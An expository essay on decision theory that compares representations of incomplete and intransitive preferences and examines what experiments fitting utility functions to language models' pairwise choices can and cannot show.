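φ(½X + ½Z, ½Y + ½Z) = ¼(φ(X, Y) + φ(X, Z) + φ(Z, Y) + φ(Z, Z)) = ¼(1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = −¼,

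so her preference reverses. Without this reversal, she could have no best lottery. Under independence, moving probability from Y to X always improves a lottery, and so does moving it from Z to Y or from X to Z. Every lottery between the three gives at least one of them some probability, so some other lottery would always beat it.

Cycles can also appear among lotteries when preferences over sure outcomes are perfectly transitive. Brandl and Brandt call this the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. Suppose an agent ranks five outcomes from 1, the worst, to 5, and prefers whichever lottery is more likely to yield the better outcome. Consider these three:

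- P gives outcome 4 with probability 0.6 and outcome 1 otherwise;
- Q gives outcome 3 for certain;
- R gives outcome 5 with probability 0.4 and outcome 2 otherwise.

P beats Q with probability 0.6, and Q beats R with probability 0.6. But R beats P with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. So finding no cycles among sure outcomes in an experiment does not rule out cycles among gambles.

### Groups of utilities

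Fishburn's representation cannot distinguish a gap from indifference, because φ(p, q) = 0 in both cases. To allow for both gaps and cycles, economists used several sets of utility functions. X ≽ Y then holds exactly when, in *at least one* set, every function scores X at least as high as Y. With only one set, this is the representation from the previous section.

For May's partners, let intelligence, looks and wealth be three utility functions, and let any two of them form a group. Intelligence and wealth both rank X above Y, intelligence and looks both rank Y above Z, and looks and wealth both rank Z above X. In each case only one function gives the reverse ranking, and one function is not a group, so all three preferences are strict. This representation therefore reproduces Condorcet's cycle.

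*Utility representation of an incomplete and nontransitive preference relation* (Nishimura and Ok, 2016) proves that a representation of this form exists for every continuous preference relation on a compact metric space, provided that each option ranks at least as high as itself. The proof is short when there are finitely many options. Each preference X ≽ Y, combined only with the ranking of each option as equal to itself, forms a transitive relation, so some set of utilities represents it. These sets are the groups in the representation, and together they yield exactly the original preferences, even if those are incomplete or intransitive.

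This construction uses a separate group for every preference, so it only restates the relation. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) objects on similar grounds that the representation is hard to use, since it needs a set of sets of functions.

For lotteries, *Coalitional Expected Multi‐Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2019) assumes only independence and that each lottery ranks at least as high as itself. In its veto form, the result is that p ≽ q exactly when every group contains at least one function whose expected value is at least as high for p as for q. A draft of the paper (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) shows that we can always translate this into the "at least one group agrees" form, though the groups may change. The groups stay the same in the two-of-three example, because at least two functions agree exactly when every pair contains one that agrees.

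The draft then works out what the other axioms add to the veto form when the set of outcomes is compact:

- If preferences are complete, we can choose the groups so that any two of them share a member.
- If preferences are complete, continuous and free of strict cycles, we can choose them so that one function belongs to every group.
- If preferences are continuous and transitive, each group needs only one member, which gives Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem.

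When preferences are complete, one option is strictly preferred to another only if every function in some group favours it. A function that belongs to every group therefore prevents strict cycles, because its value would have to rise at every step and still end where it started. In the two-of-three example, any two pairs share a function, so preferences are complete. But no function belongs to all three pairs, so the cycle can occur.

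An agent's settled preferences may be transitive even when its forced choices are not. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) uses one relation for the comparisons an agent finds easy and another for everything it picks when it must choose. The first relation is transitive but can leave some pairs unranked, while the second covers every pair but can contain cycles. If the agent finds it easy to prefer A+ to A, and picks A over B, the model requires it to pick A+ over B too. So in a cycle of three strict picks, none of the comparisons can be easy. The model suits the forced-choice format, except that it does not allow for random answers.

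### Suzumura consistency

In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed a condition weaker than transitivity. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. That is, whenever X₁ ≽ X₂ ≽ … ≽ Xₙ, Xₙ ≻ X₁ is false. The coffee drinker who cannot taste a single grain of sugar violates this condition, because she is indifferent between each cup and the next but strictly prefers one of the two end cups to the other.

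For complete preferences, consistency is equivalent to transitivity. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, consistency rules out Z ≻ X, so completeness implies X ≽ Z. Incomplete preferences can be consistent without being transitive, because the agent may neither prefer one of X and Z nor be indifferent between them. Suzumura proved that preferences have a complete, transitive extension that keeps all their strict preferences and indifferences if and only if they are consistent. Szpilrajn's theorem covers the case of transitive preferences.

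Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that this is all rationality requires. If an agent need not compare every pair, it seems odd to insist that she compare X with Z just because she has compared each with Y. Bradley's example is a teacher who knows her students' marks only within a range:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
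| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats students as level in a subject if their ranges of marks overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is clearly better at maths and their English marks overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol equally because each is better at one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, so she leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann at least as high as Carol. Bradley accepts that she may do so but denies that she must. However, she must not rank Carol above Ann.

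The example depends on treating Bob and Carol as exactly equal. The flat-hunter of the previous section also faced options that were each better in one respect, and she had a gap between them. If the teacher has a gap between Bob and Carol too, her preferences are transitive after all. This objection does not defeat Bradley's general argument, but an example in which the indifference was beyond doubt would make it stronger.

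Bradley also proposes a rule for choosing. The agent eliminates every option that is worse than another on the menu, then every option she ranks equal to an eliminated one, and repeats this until she can eliminate no more. For finitely many options, the rule leaves at least one option on every menu exactly when her preferences are Suzumura consistent. Oddly, the teacher may choose Carol when only Ann and Carol are available, but not when Bob is also available. Bob is eliminated because he is worse than Ann, and Carol is then eliminated because the teacher ranks her equal to Bob.

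### What each representation forbids

A representation that fits every possible set of answers cannot be tested. For sure options, the representations differ greatly in how much they exclude:

| Representation | Forbidden among sure options | Added restriction on lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| One utility function | Gaps and all failures of transitivity | Independence, if the function gives expected utilities |
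| One set of utility functions | All failures of transitivity | Independence, if the functions give expected utilities |
| Suzumura-consistent preferences | Cycles of weak preferences that contain a strict one | None |
| Fishburn's φ | Nothing | The scores for sure options determine every preference between lotteries |
| Any number of groups of utilities | Nothing | Independence, if the functions give expected utilities |

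Fishburn's representation can even fit the sweetening pattern, if φ is zero between B and both A and A+. Majority voting is just as flexible if the number of voters is unlimited. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) restates a lemma that, for any skew-symmetric table of rational numbers, some electorate has majority margins proportional to its entries.

Choices between lotteries can test these models. On Fishburn's account, an agent who prefers X to both Y and Z must prefer X to every lottery between Y and Z. In the equal-strength cycle, she must also have no preference between m and a lottery that gives X with probability two thirds and Z with probability one third. Independence instead requires her to prefer the second lottery, because it is m with Y replaced by X.

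An experimenter who asks only about sure options has to restrict the preference model in advance. For example, the "any two of three utilities" model rules out every gap, and Tversky's model rules out choosing an option that is worse on every attribute. But Tversky chose the attributes himself and showed them to his subjects. Nobody knows beforehand which attributes a language model's answers depend on, and an analyst who could choose them after seeing the answers could explain almost any cycle.

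## What repeated choices can and cannot reveal

The representations discussed so far describe an agent that either prefers X to Y or does not. Experiments with language models yield frequencies, such as a model choosing a kayak over a horse in 70% of trials. To test a representation against these frequencies, we need a rule for how often an agent with given preferences makes each choice.

Researchers can also read the model's probability for each answer directly, as Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober do in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (2026). That removes sampling error, but a probability of 0.7 could still come from a small difference in utility or from a conflict between several rankings.

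### One score plus noise

The simplest rule gives each option a fixed score u(X), adds a random error to each score, and picks the option with the higher total. If P(X, Y) is the probability of choosing X over Y, then

P(X, Y) = Pr(u(X) + ε_X > u(Y) + ε_Y).

In the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, the errors are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution. The difference between two of them then follows a logistic distribution, which gives

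P(X, Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(X) − u(Y)))).

The Thurstonian model, which goes back to work by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in the 1920s, uses normal errors. If they are independent, with standard deviations σ_X and σ_Y, then

P(X, Y) = Φ((u(X) − u(Y)) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Some writers, including Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, use Thurstone's name only for the case in which every option has the same standard deviation.

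Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of picking A over C equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. If an agent picks A over B three times out of four, and B over C equally often, both odds are 3 to 1. The odds of A over C must then be 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. The Thurstonian model with equal standard deviations predicts 91%, so it would take a lot of data to tell the two models apart.

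### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Other tests do not depend on the shape of the errors. Suppose A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time. There are three standard conditions on how often A must beat C:

| Stochastic transitivity | P(A, C) must be at least | Minimum if P(A, B) = 0.8 and P(B, C) = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | one half | 0.5 |
| Moderate | the smaller of P(A, B) and P(B, C) | 0.6 |
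| Strong | the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C) | 0.8 |

The weak condition requires only that majority choices be transitive. Song and colleagues point out that it holds exactly when some utility function ranks the options in the same order as the majority choices.

Scores with independent, identically distributed errors imply the strong condition. "Identically distributed" means that every option's error comes from the same distribution. The difference between two errors then has the same distribution for every pair, and that distribution is symmetric around zero. So there is a single function F, with F(0) = ½, such that

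P(X, Y) = F(u(X) − u(Y)).

We assume the errors vary continuously enough for F to be strictly increasing. If P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least ½, then u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C). The score difference between A and C is therefore at least as large as the one between A and B and the one between B and C. Since F is increasing, P(A, C) is at least as large as both P(A, B) and P(B, C).

A near-converse also holds. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) restates the result that a slightly stricter version of the strong condition is equivalent to what economists call simple scalability. Under simple scalability, P(X, Y) depends only on the utilities of X and Y, rising with X's and falling with Y's. If frequencies violate the strong condition by more than sampling error, no model of this kind can fit them, whatever curve it uses.

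### When some options are noisier than others

A violation of the strong condition does not refute every single-utility model, because the noise may be unequal. Suppose the errors are independent and normal, and A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. Then:

- A beats B almost always, since Φ(1/0.14) is almost 1;
- B beats C 54% of the time, since Φ(1/10) = 0.54;
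- A beats C only 58% of the time, since Φ(2/10) = 0.58.

The strong condition would require A to beat C almost always.

This example looks very much like a preferential gap, because A is a clear improvement on B, yet replacing B with A hardly changes the result against C. A model that fits a separate standard deviation to each option can therefore represent a gap as one option with a very noisy utility.

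Normal errors do guarantee the moderate condition. Let d(X, Y) be the denominator in the Thurstonian formula, √(σ_X² + σ_Y²). It behaves like a distance, in that d(A, C) is never more than d(A, B) + d(B, C). If u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C), then

(u(A) − u(C)) / d(A, C) ≥ ((u(A) − u(B)) + (u(B) − u(C))) / (d(A, B) + d(B, C)).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the ratios for A against B and for B against C, so it is at least as large as the smaller ratio. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2024) proves that a condition of this kind is the only testable implication of models that divide a utility difference by a distance. In such models, the distance can represent how hard two options are to compare. Si gives the example of laptops, which are easy to compare if they differ only in colour and much harder if they differ in brand, operating system, speed and storage.

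With other kinds of error, even the weak condition can fail. Makhijani and Ugander use the example of Efron's dice, whose faces are:

- A: 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0
- B: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3
- C: 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2
- D: 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1

Four dice can be numbered so that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability two-thirds. Each die has a fixed average and rolls independently of the others, so this is a model of scores plus noise, yet its majority choices form a cycle.

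Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) note in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that any random utilities over finitely many options can be written as a score plus an error. Saying that an agent has "one utility plus noise" therefore means little until we restrict the noise.

There are practical reasons to restrict it a lot. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that the strong condition allows researchers to estimate choice frequencies well, while the moderate and weak conditions do not. The weak condition, for example, implies only that the higher-ranked option in a pair is chosen at least half the time, which does little to help predict choices between untested pairs. Makhijani and Ugander also prove that, within a broad class of models, any model that can produce cycles lacks a concave log-likelihood, the property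 that makes the Bradley–Terry model easy to fit. Neither reason is evidence that an agent has only one utility function.

### Drawing a ranking at random

In an experiment on snack foods that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. Under the strong condition, the last figure would have to be at least 84%. But a population in which everyone has a fixed ranking and never makes a mistake could produce all three figures:

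| Share of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's |

A single agent could produce the same frequencies by drawing one of these rankings at random for each choice. This is the mixture model, which *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls the general random utility model. P(X, Y) is the total weight of the rankings that put X above Y.

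A researcher can also create a mixture of rankings by pooling answers to different wordings of a question. If a language model follows one ranking under one wording and another ranking under a second, the pooled frequencies reflect both rankings, even if the model always answers each wording the same way.

To test the mixture model, take the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A". No ranking can make all three true, because that would be a cycle. No ranking can make all three false either, because that would be a cycle in the other direction. Every ranking therefore makes one or two of them true, and averaging over the rankings gives

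1 ≤ P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) ≤ 2.

If a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, the three probabilities add up to 2, the most that a mixture of rankings allows. Equal weights on the three rankings in Condorcet's cycle produce this pattern. If each probability is 0.9, the total is 2.7, which no mixture can produce.

A mixture can therefore violate even the weak condition, and frequencies can satisfy that condition without coming from a mixture. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, A always beats B and B always beats C, but A beats C only half the time. The three frequencies in the inequality add up to 2.5, which is too high for a mixture. Since neither condition implies the other, researchers who test language models check both.

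Passing this test is little evidence that an agent has several rankings. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models add random errors to a single utility, and each draw of the errors ranks all the options. Both are therefore special cases of the mixture model, and the choice frequencies they produce always pass. Evidence for several rankings has to come from frequencies that a suitably restricted single-utility model cannot fit.

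For up to five options, frequencies that satisfy the inequality for every three options always come from some mixture. With six or more, they may not, as Candeal's example shows. Its agent prefers H1 to L2 and L3, H2 to L1 and L3, and H3 to L1 and L2, and has no other preferences. If she always picks the option she prefers, and tosses a fair coin when she has no preference, her frequencies satisfy the inequality for every three options, but no mixture produces them.

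But they do not come from a mixture. Every ranking in the mixture would have to agree with her preferences, because she always follows them. By the earlier argument, such a ranking can put at most one L above the H with the same number. So P(L1, H1), P(L2, H2) and P(L3, H3) could add up to at most 1, but her coin tosses make them add up to 1.5.

Si notes that the number of extra inequalities grows exponentially with the number of options, and that finding a complete list remains an open problem. One can instead search directly for weights on rankings that reproduce the frequencies. Seven options have 5,040 rankings, which is manageable, but fifty have about 3 × 10^64. With fifty options, a violation of the inequality by any three still rules out a mixture of rankings, but finding no violation leaves open whether a mixture fits.

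### Forced choices across a gap

The mixture model and the multi-utility representation both involve several rankings. The mixture model draws one ranking for each choice, and that ranking covers all the options, so the agent always has a preference when it chooses. In a multi-utility representation, all the functions apply at once, and two options are left unranked if the functions disagree about their order. The woman choosing a flat leaves A and B unranked in this way, and her preferences do not imply how often she will pick A if she has to choose.

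*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) suggests how someone might make such a choice. She averages her two utilities, with weight w on one and 1 − w on the other. The value of w varies from one choice to the next, following a beta distribution with mean t that is concentrated enough for a normal distribution to approximate it.

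Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be X's advantages over Y on the two utilities. She picks X when wΔ₁ + (1 − w)Δ₂ is positive. If τ is the standard deviation of w, this sum has mean tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂ and standard deviation τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|, so

P(X, Y) ≈ Φ((tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|)).

This resembles the Thurstonian formula, with the average of the two utilities as the score, but here the amount of noise depends on the pair and tends to be largest when the two utilities disagree. To an observer who assumes one utility function, she appears to make random mistakes, although she never picks an option that is worse on both utilities. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that forced choices can make a fully rational person look "bounded-rational".

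For the flats, suppose w has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Choice | Advantage in size | Advantage in location | Average advantage | Noise | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 100% |
| A+ over B | 2.2 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 69% |
| A over B | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.4 | 50% |
| A over D | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 99% |

Flat A+ has the same average advantage over flat A as over flat B, but it wins 100% of the time against A and only 69% against B. Identically distributed errors could not produce this difference. She also has a preferential gap between A and D, yet she picks A 99% of the time, so nearly unanimous answers don't show that an agent has a preference.

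Each value of w also ranks all the flats, apart from a few values that produce ties. Drawing a weight is the same as drawing a ranking, so her choice frequencies are those of a mixture of rankings. Someone else could have a complete ranking at every moment but change it at random with the same probabilities. The two people's frequencies would be the same however often an experimenter repeated the pairwise questions.

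This match depends on how she chooses between options that her preferences don't rank. The coin-tossing agent in Candeal's example also had transitive, incomplete preferences, but no mixture could reproduce her choice frequencies. So neither passing nor failing the mixture test rules out a multi-utility representation.

### Evidence that could separate the models

Random choice can have other causes. In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) develop methods for identifying when random choice could come from indifference, indecision, or a willingness to try out options. For language models, three changes to the standard experiment look useful: sweetening, permission to decline, and linked choices.

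Suppose an agent picks A over B half the time, and picks A+, a sweetened (improved) version of A, over A 99% of the time. If the agent has a single utility with independent, identically distributed errors, A and B must have the same utility, so the agent must also pick A+ over B 99% of the time. A much lower rate would count against all models of this kind, but not against a single utility with unequal noise, since B's utility might just be very noisy.

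Sweetening both options helps with this. Suppose B+ also beats B 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and normal, then either A+ beats B at least 95% of the time or B+ beats A at least 95% of the time. To win 99% of the time, an improvement must be at least 2.33 times the combined noise in the two versions of the option. When the option with the larger improvement competes with the original version of the other one, the noise can be at most √2 times what this limit allows. The improvement is then still at least 1.65 times the noise, which gives 95%.

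If both rates stay near one half, independent normal noise cannot explain the choices. A mixture still can, if it ranks B and B+ above both A and A+ half the time and below both the other half.

An agent with a gap in its preferences might decline to choose if allowed to, whereas one that draws a complete ranking for each choice has no need to. But an agent with a single utility function might also decline when two options are too close for it to tell apart. Benavoli and colleagues model this with a threshold σ. The agent picks an option only if its utility exceeds the other's by more than σ, and otherwise cannot choose. They distinguish this from true incomparability, which comes from having several utilities.

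Two patterns would count against the threshold explanation. First, an agent might decline to choose between options such as A and D, even though it picks A 99% of the time when it has to answer. Under the threshold explanation, it should decline mainly when its forced choices are less one-sided. Second, an agent might rank A++ above A+ and A+ above A, but decline to rank B against any of them. Under the threshold explanation, the utilities of A++ and A would then differ by more than 2σ, so B could not be within σ of both.

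The standard prompt provides little evidence of this kind. Wasson and colleagues asked models to reply only with the number of one of two situations. One model, Gemini, sometimes gave answers such as "Both" or "Neither" a probability of up to 0.074%. The prompt did not offer those answers, so the low figure does not show how often Gemini would have declined to choose if the prompt had allowed it.

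Answers to separate prompts show how often each option wins, but not which answers occur together. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, and an experimenter asks about all three pairs in one conversation. If the model draws one ranking at random and uses it for the whole conversation, its three answers never form a cycle. If it answers each question independently, they form a cycle in one direction or the other in a third of conversations, because (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3.

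The same idea works with sweetening, where A+ is an improved version of A. Suppose an agent chooses A over B half the time, and A+ over B half the time. If it keeps one ranking throughout a conversation, with A+ above A, it will never pick A over B and then B over A+. If it tosses a coin for each choice, it will do this in a quarter of conversations. A mixture agent that draws a new ranking for every question will also do this in a quarter of conversations, if half its draws put B above both A and A+ and the other half put B below both. Linked choices can therefore show whether a ranking lasts through a conversation, but not whether the agent has a ranking at each moment.

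Memory makes these results harder to interpret. A language model that can see its earlier answers may give later ones that fit them, whatever its preferences were at the start. Song and colleagues test models both when they can see their ten most recent choices and when they can see none, and experiments with linked choices would need a similar comparison. An agent with a gap in its preferences might also let its first pick decide its later ones, which would then look as if they came from a complete ranking.

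## Experiments that fit one utility to a model's choices

The main evidence that one utility function can describe a language model's preferences comes from experiments that fit scores to some of its answers and use them to predict others. The easiest test is to predict the model's choice from a pair of options that was not used in the fit. It is harder to predict its choices when the set of options changes, and harder still to predict other kinds of behaviour, such as how well it writes when an outcome it prefers is at stake.

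### Predicting unseen pairs

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models, all from 2024 or earlier, to choose between pairs drawn from their 500 outcomes. Eighteen of the models had open weights and five were proprietary. They fitted a Thurstonian model to each language model's answers, with a separate mean utility and variance for every outcome, then used it to predict the majority answer for pairs left out of the fit. Accuracy rose steadily with the scale of the language model.

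They also drew sets of three outcomes at random and calculated the probability that answers sampled from the model would form a cycle. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. For the largest models, the probability was below 1%.

This measure reflects both transitivity and consistency from one trial to the next. If a model's majority choices were perfectly transitive but it gave the majority answer only 60% of the time, its sampled answers would still form cycles 24% of the time. Larger models answer more consistently, so some of the fall in cycles would have happened even if their majority choices had been no more transitive. However, a cycle rate below 1% requires both transitive majority choices and consistent answers.

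The fitted utilities are also fairly robust to changes in the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questions for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and option labels, and after long extracts from software projects. The mean utilities correlated strongly across these versions, so the scores are unlikely to be due to one particular prompt. This is weaker evidence that each model has only one ranking, because a model that mixed two rankings in stable proportions would also have stable averages.

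Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the exercise on seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They used four sets of between 136 and 168 outcomes. In three sets, each outcome saved a stated number of people of some religion, people of some country, or animals of some species. The fourth consisted of political policies. For each model and set, they left out 5% of the pairs and fitted a Thurstonian model to a sample of the rest. Its accuracy on the pairs left out was:

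| Outcomes | Mean of the seven models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religions | 0.986 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Animals | 0.937 | 0.916 | 0.959 |
| Countries | 0.934 | 0.891 | 0.952 |
| Policies | 0.921 | 0.889 | 0.958 |
| All four sets | 0.944 | 0.889 | 1.000 |

Many of these pairs are easy. A model can choose between saving 60 giraffes and saving one without comparing giraffes with anything else. Within a single religion, country or species, the fitted utilities almost always rose with the number saved (the average rank correlation was 0.9998). Numbers probably also explain why accuracy was highest for religions, where an outcome could save one to 1,000 people, and lowest for policies, which have no numbers to compare.

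*Incoherent Values?* (2026) makes a similar point about ladders of seven statements that differ only in degree. A model might choose correctly between statements on the same ladder 90% of the time but still have much less coherent preferences when it compares them with other statements. The study therefore also compares every statement on a ladder with 30 from outside it. Even so, an accuracy of 0.921 on policies, which range from child tax credits to the death penalty, is far above the 0.5 that guessing would give.

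### What the accuracy figures leave open

This kind of accuracy counts a prediction as correct if it matches the model's majority answer, so a pair with a 51 to 49 split counts the same as one with a 99 to 1 split. In the snack experiment described earlier, a single ranking predicts the majority choice in all three pairs, so its accuracy is 100%. But the choice frequencies violate strong stochastic transitivity, which rules out a single utility with identically distributed errors.

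Some researchers record how often a model makes each choice, then discard those frequencies at this step. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) asks a model about all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, ten times each, but measures coherence by accuracy with a threshold at one half. Chawla and colleagues keep the frequencies and find that mixtures of several rankings often predict unseen choices better than one ranking does. Zhou and Ackerman's data could hardly show such a difference, because they elicited preferences at temperature zero, where a model almost always repeats its most probable answer.

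The case for completeness is weaker than the case for transitivity. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, and find that larger models are more decisive. They call this "a form of emerging completeness", but warn that the resulting preferences might be random arrangements. A more basic problem is that an agent can choose decisively between two options despite a preferential gap between them, as the woman choosing a flat did with A and D.

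Among flats A, A+, B and D, her only preference is for A+ over A, so she has gaps in five of the six pairs. Suppose she makes forced choices as before, with a weight on size that varies around one half, and an experimenter gives each flat a single score, its size plus its location. Depending on how much her weight varies, the results are:

| Measure | Standard deviation of 0.1 | Standard deviation of 0.02 |
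|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a preferential gap | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Average share of answers for the more popular flat | 86% | 92% |
| Chance that sampled answers about three flats form a cycle | 4% | 0.1% |
| Majority choices that the single score predicts, leaving out the tie between A and B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Her preferences are equally incomplete in both columns. But in the right-hand column she is decisive, her choices almost never form a cycle, and one score predicts them perfectly. We would therefore expect results like those of Mazeika and colleagues from an agent with a single utility, but also from an agent that has many gaps in its preferences and settles them consistently.

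Researchers still use decisiveness as a measure of coherence. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* scores models from 0 (ambivalent about everything) to 1 (always picks the higher-ranked item). It relates this score to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them all. But an agent that is indifferent between all the items would score 0, and no sequence of trades among them could leave it with something it ranks lower than what it started with.

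High accuracy does limit how many gaps a model can settle arbitrarily, so that its other choices don't help predict what it will pick. No set of scores could predict its choices on those pairs more than half the time, so the pairs could make up at most about 11% of the total at an accuracy of 94.4%, and about 22% at 88.9%. The limit doesn't apply to gaps that a model settles systematically, as the woman does.

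Defenders of the single-utility model can also reply that a utility that summarises choices well is useful even if the preferences have gaps. With 500 means and 500 variances, it can predict most of a large language model's answers about nearly 125,000 pairs, which would be impossible if the answers were arbitrary. It can also reveal biases that the language model would deny if asked directly, such as valuing lives in some countries more than in others. This reply seems right to me as far as prediction goes.

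 Its weak point is any use that depends on the exact size of the scores.

One such use is calculating exchange rates between lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues fit the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to a model's utilities for saving N people from each country, then calculate how many people from one country have the same utility as a given number from another. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If a model's preferences are incomplete here, there is a range of rates at which it prefers neither side, but the curves still give a single rate. The ranking of the countries could be right even if the figure of ten had little meaning.

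### Lotteries and hidden states

Mazeika and colleagues also test whether the fitted utilities behave like expected utilities. They ask models to compare ordinary outcomes with lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They compare the utility fitted to each lottery with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The gap between the two shrinks as models become more capable, including for events whose probabilities the model has to estimate. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 is roughly the weighted average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning.

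In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, choices between gambles determine how far apart two utilities are, whereas in a Thurstonian fit the distance depends on how often the model picks one outcome over the other. These two scales could easily differ, so even rough agreement between them is some evidence that the model's choices follow expected utility.

However, doing well on this test is not evidence for one utility over several. If an agent evaluates lotteries with several expected utilities, any fixed weighted average of them is also an expected utility. For example, the woman choosing a flat gives an even lottery between A+ and D an average score exactly halfway between her average scores for the two flats. A language model that settled the gaps in its preferences by averaging in the same way could also do well on this test.

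A related experiment uses 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. For example, one starting state might be more likely than the other to lead to a promotion. In larger models, the utilities of the starting states more closely match the values calculated from the final states' utilities and the probabilities of reaching them. The match was much worse when Mazeika and colleagues made the probabilities unrealistic, so that hard work made promotion less likely. The models' answers may therefore depend on familiar associations between events as well as on the stated probabilities.

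As a language model reads the description of an outcome, it computes lists of numbers called hidden states. Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of these numbers, to predict the outcome's mean utility and variance. In larger models, utilities from the probes predicted choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the answers.

So the hidden states contain enough information to recover a score for each outcome, but they may contain more than one score per outcome. If one probe could recover a flat's size and another its location, a third could recover their average, because a sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum. To find out whether there are several scores, a researcher would have to look for them separately.

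Mazeika and colleagues also asked questions with no list of options, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities were therefore successful at predicting answers outside the forced-choice format, though in many cases a model still named an option with a lower fitted utility.

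### Changing the menu

When GPT-4o chooses between $3,000 and a car, it answers "A" whichever option comes first. It takes $10,000 over the car in either order, and it takes the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model is indifferent at $3,000 and expresses this by answering "A". In support, they find that treating such pairs as even splits makes the fitted utilities more accurate on unseen pairs.

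Two other explanations fit equally well. GPT-4o might have a preferential gap that covers a range of sums between $1,000 and $10,000. If it were exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should take $3,100 over the car, but the example doesn't test a change that small. The model might instead have a constant bias towards "A" that decides the answer only when the options are close in value. Averaging over the two orders would improve the fit under all three explanations.

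*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, by Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster, separates the effect of an option's position from that of its content. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios and to answer with a single letter. Each portfolio had an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) between 10% and 55%. For the seven open models, they read the probability of each letter directly. For the five proprietary models, they mostly relied on repeated answers.

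Their theoretical starting point is that the rule by which a language model turns internal scores into probabilities is identical to a random utility model with Gumbel errors. This is correct, but it puts no restriction on preferences, because any set of positive probabilities for a single prompt can be written that way. The informative tests compare answers to different prompts. Each test has a maximum score of 1:

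| Test | What it measures | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| "Completeness" | Probability that the answer is one of the letters on the menu | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | Whether the model favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Whether gradual changes to a portfolio take the model through a point of even odds | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Whether a third choice agrees with the ranking that two others imply | 0.857 to 1.000 |
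| Reflexivity | Whether two identical portfolios get equal probabilities | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Whether the odds between two portfolios stay the same when a worse third one joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

"Completeness" here means only that the model answers with one of the options offered. The larger of two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored lowest, giving about a quarter of its probability to other words or symbols. Buchanan and Foster note that some models put formatting marks such as asterisks before an answer. The larger Llama scored 1.000 for transitivity, so it had no evident trouble ranking portfolios.

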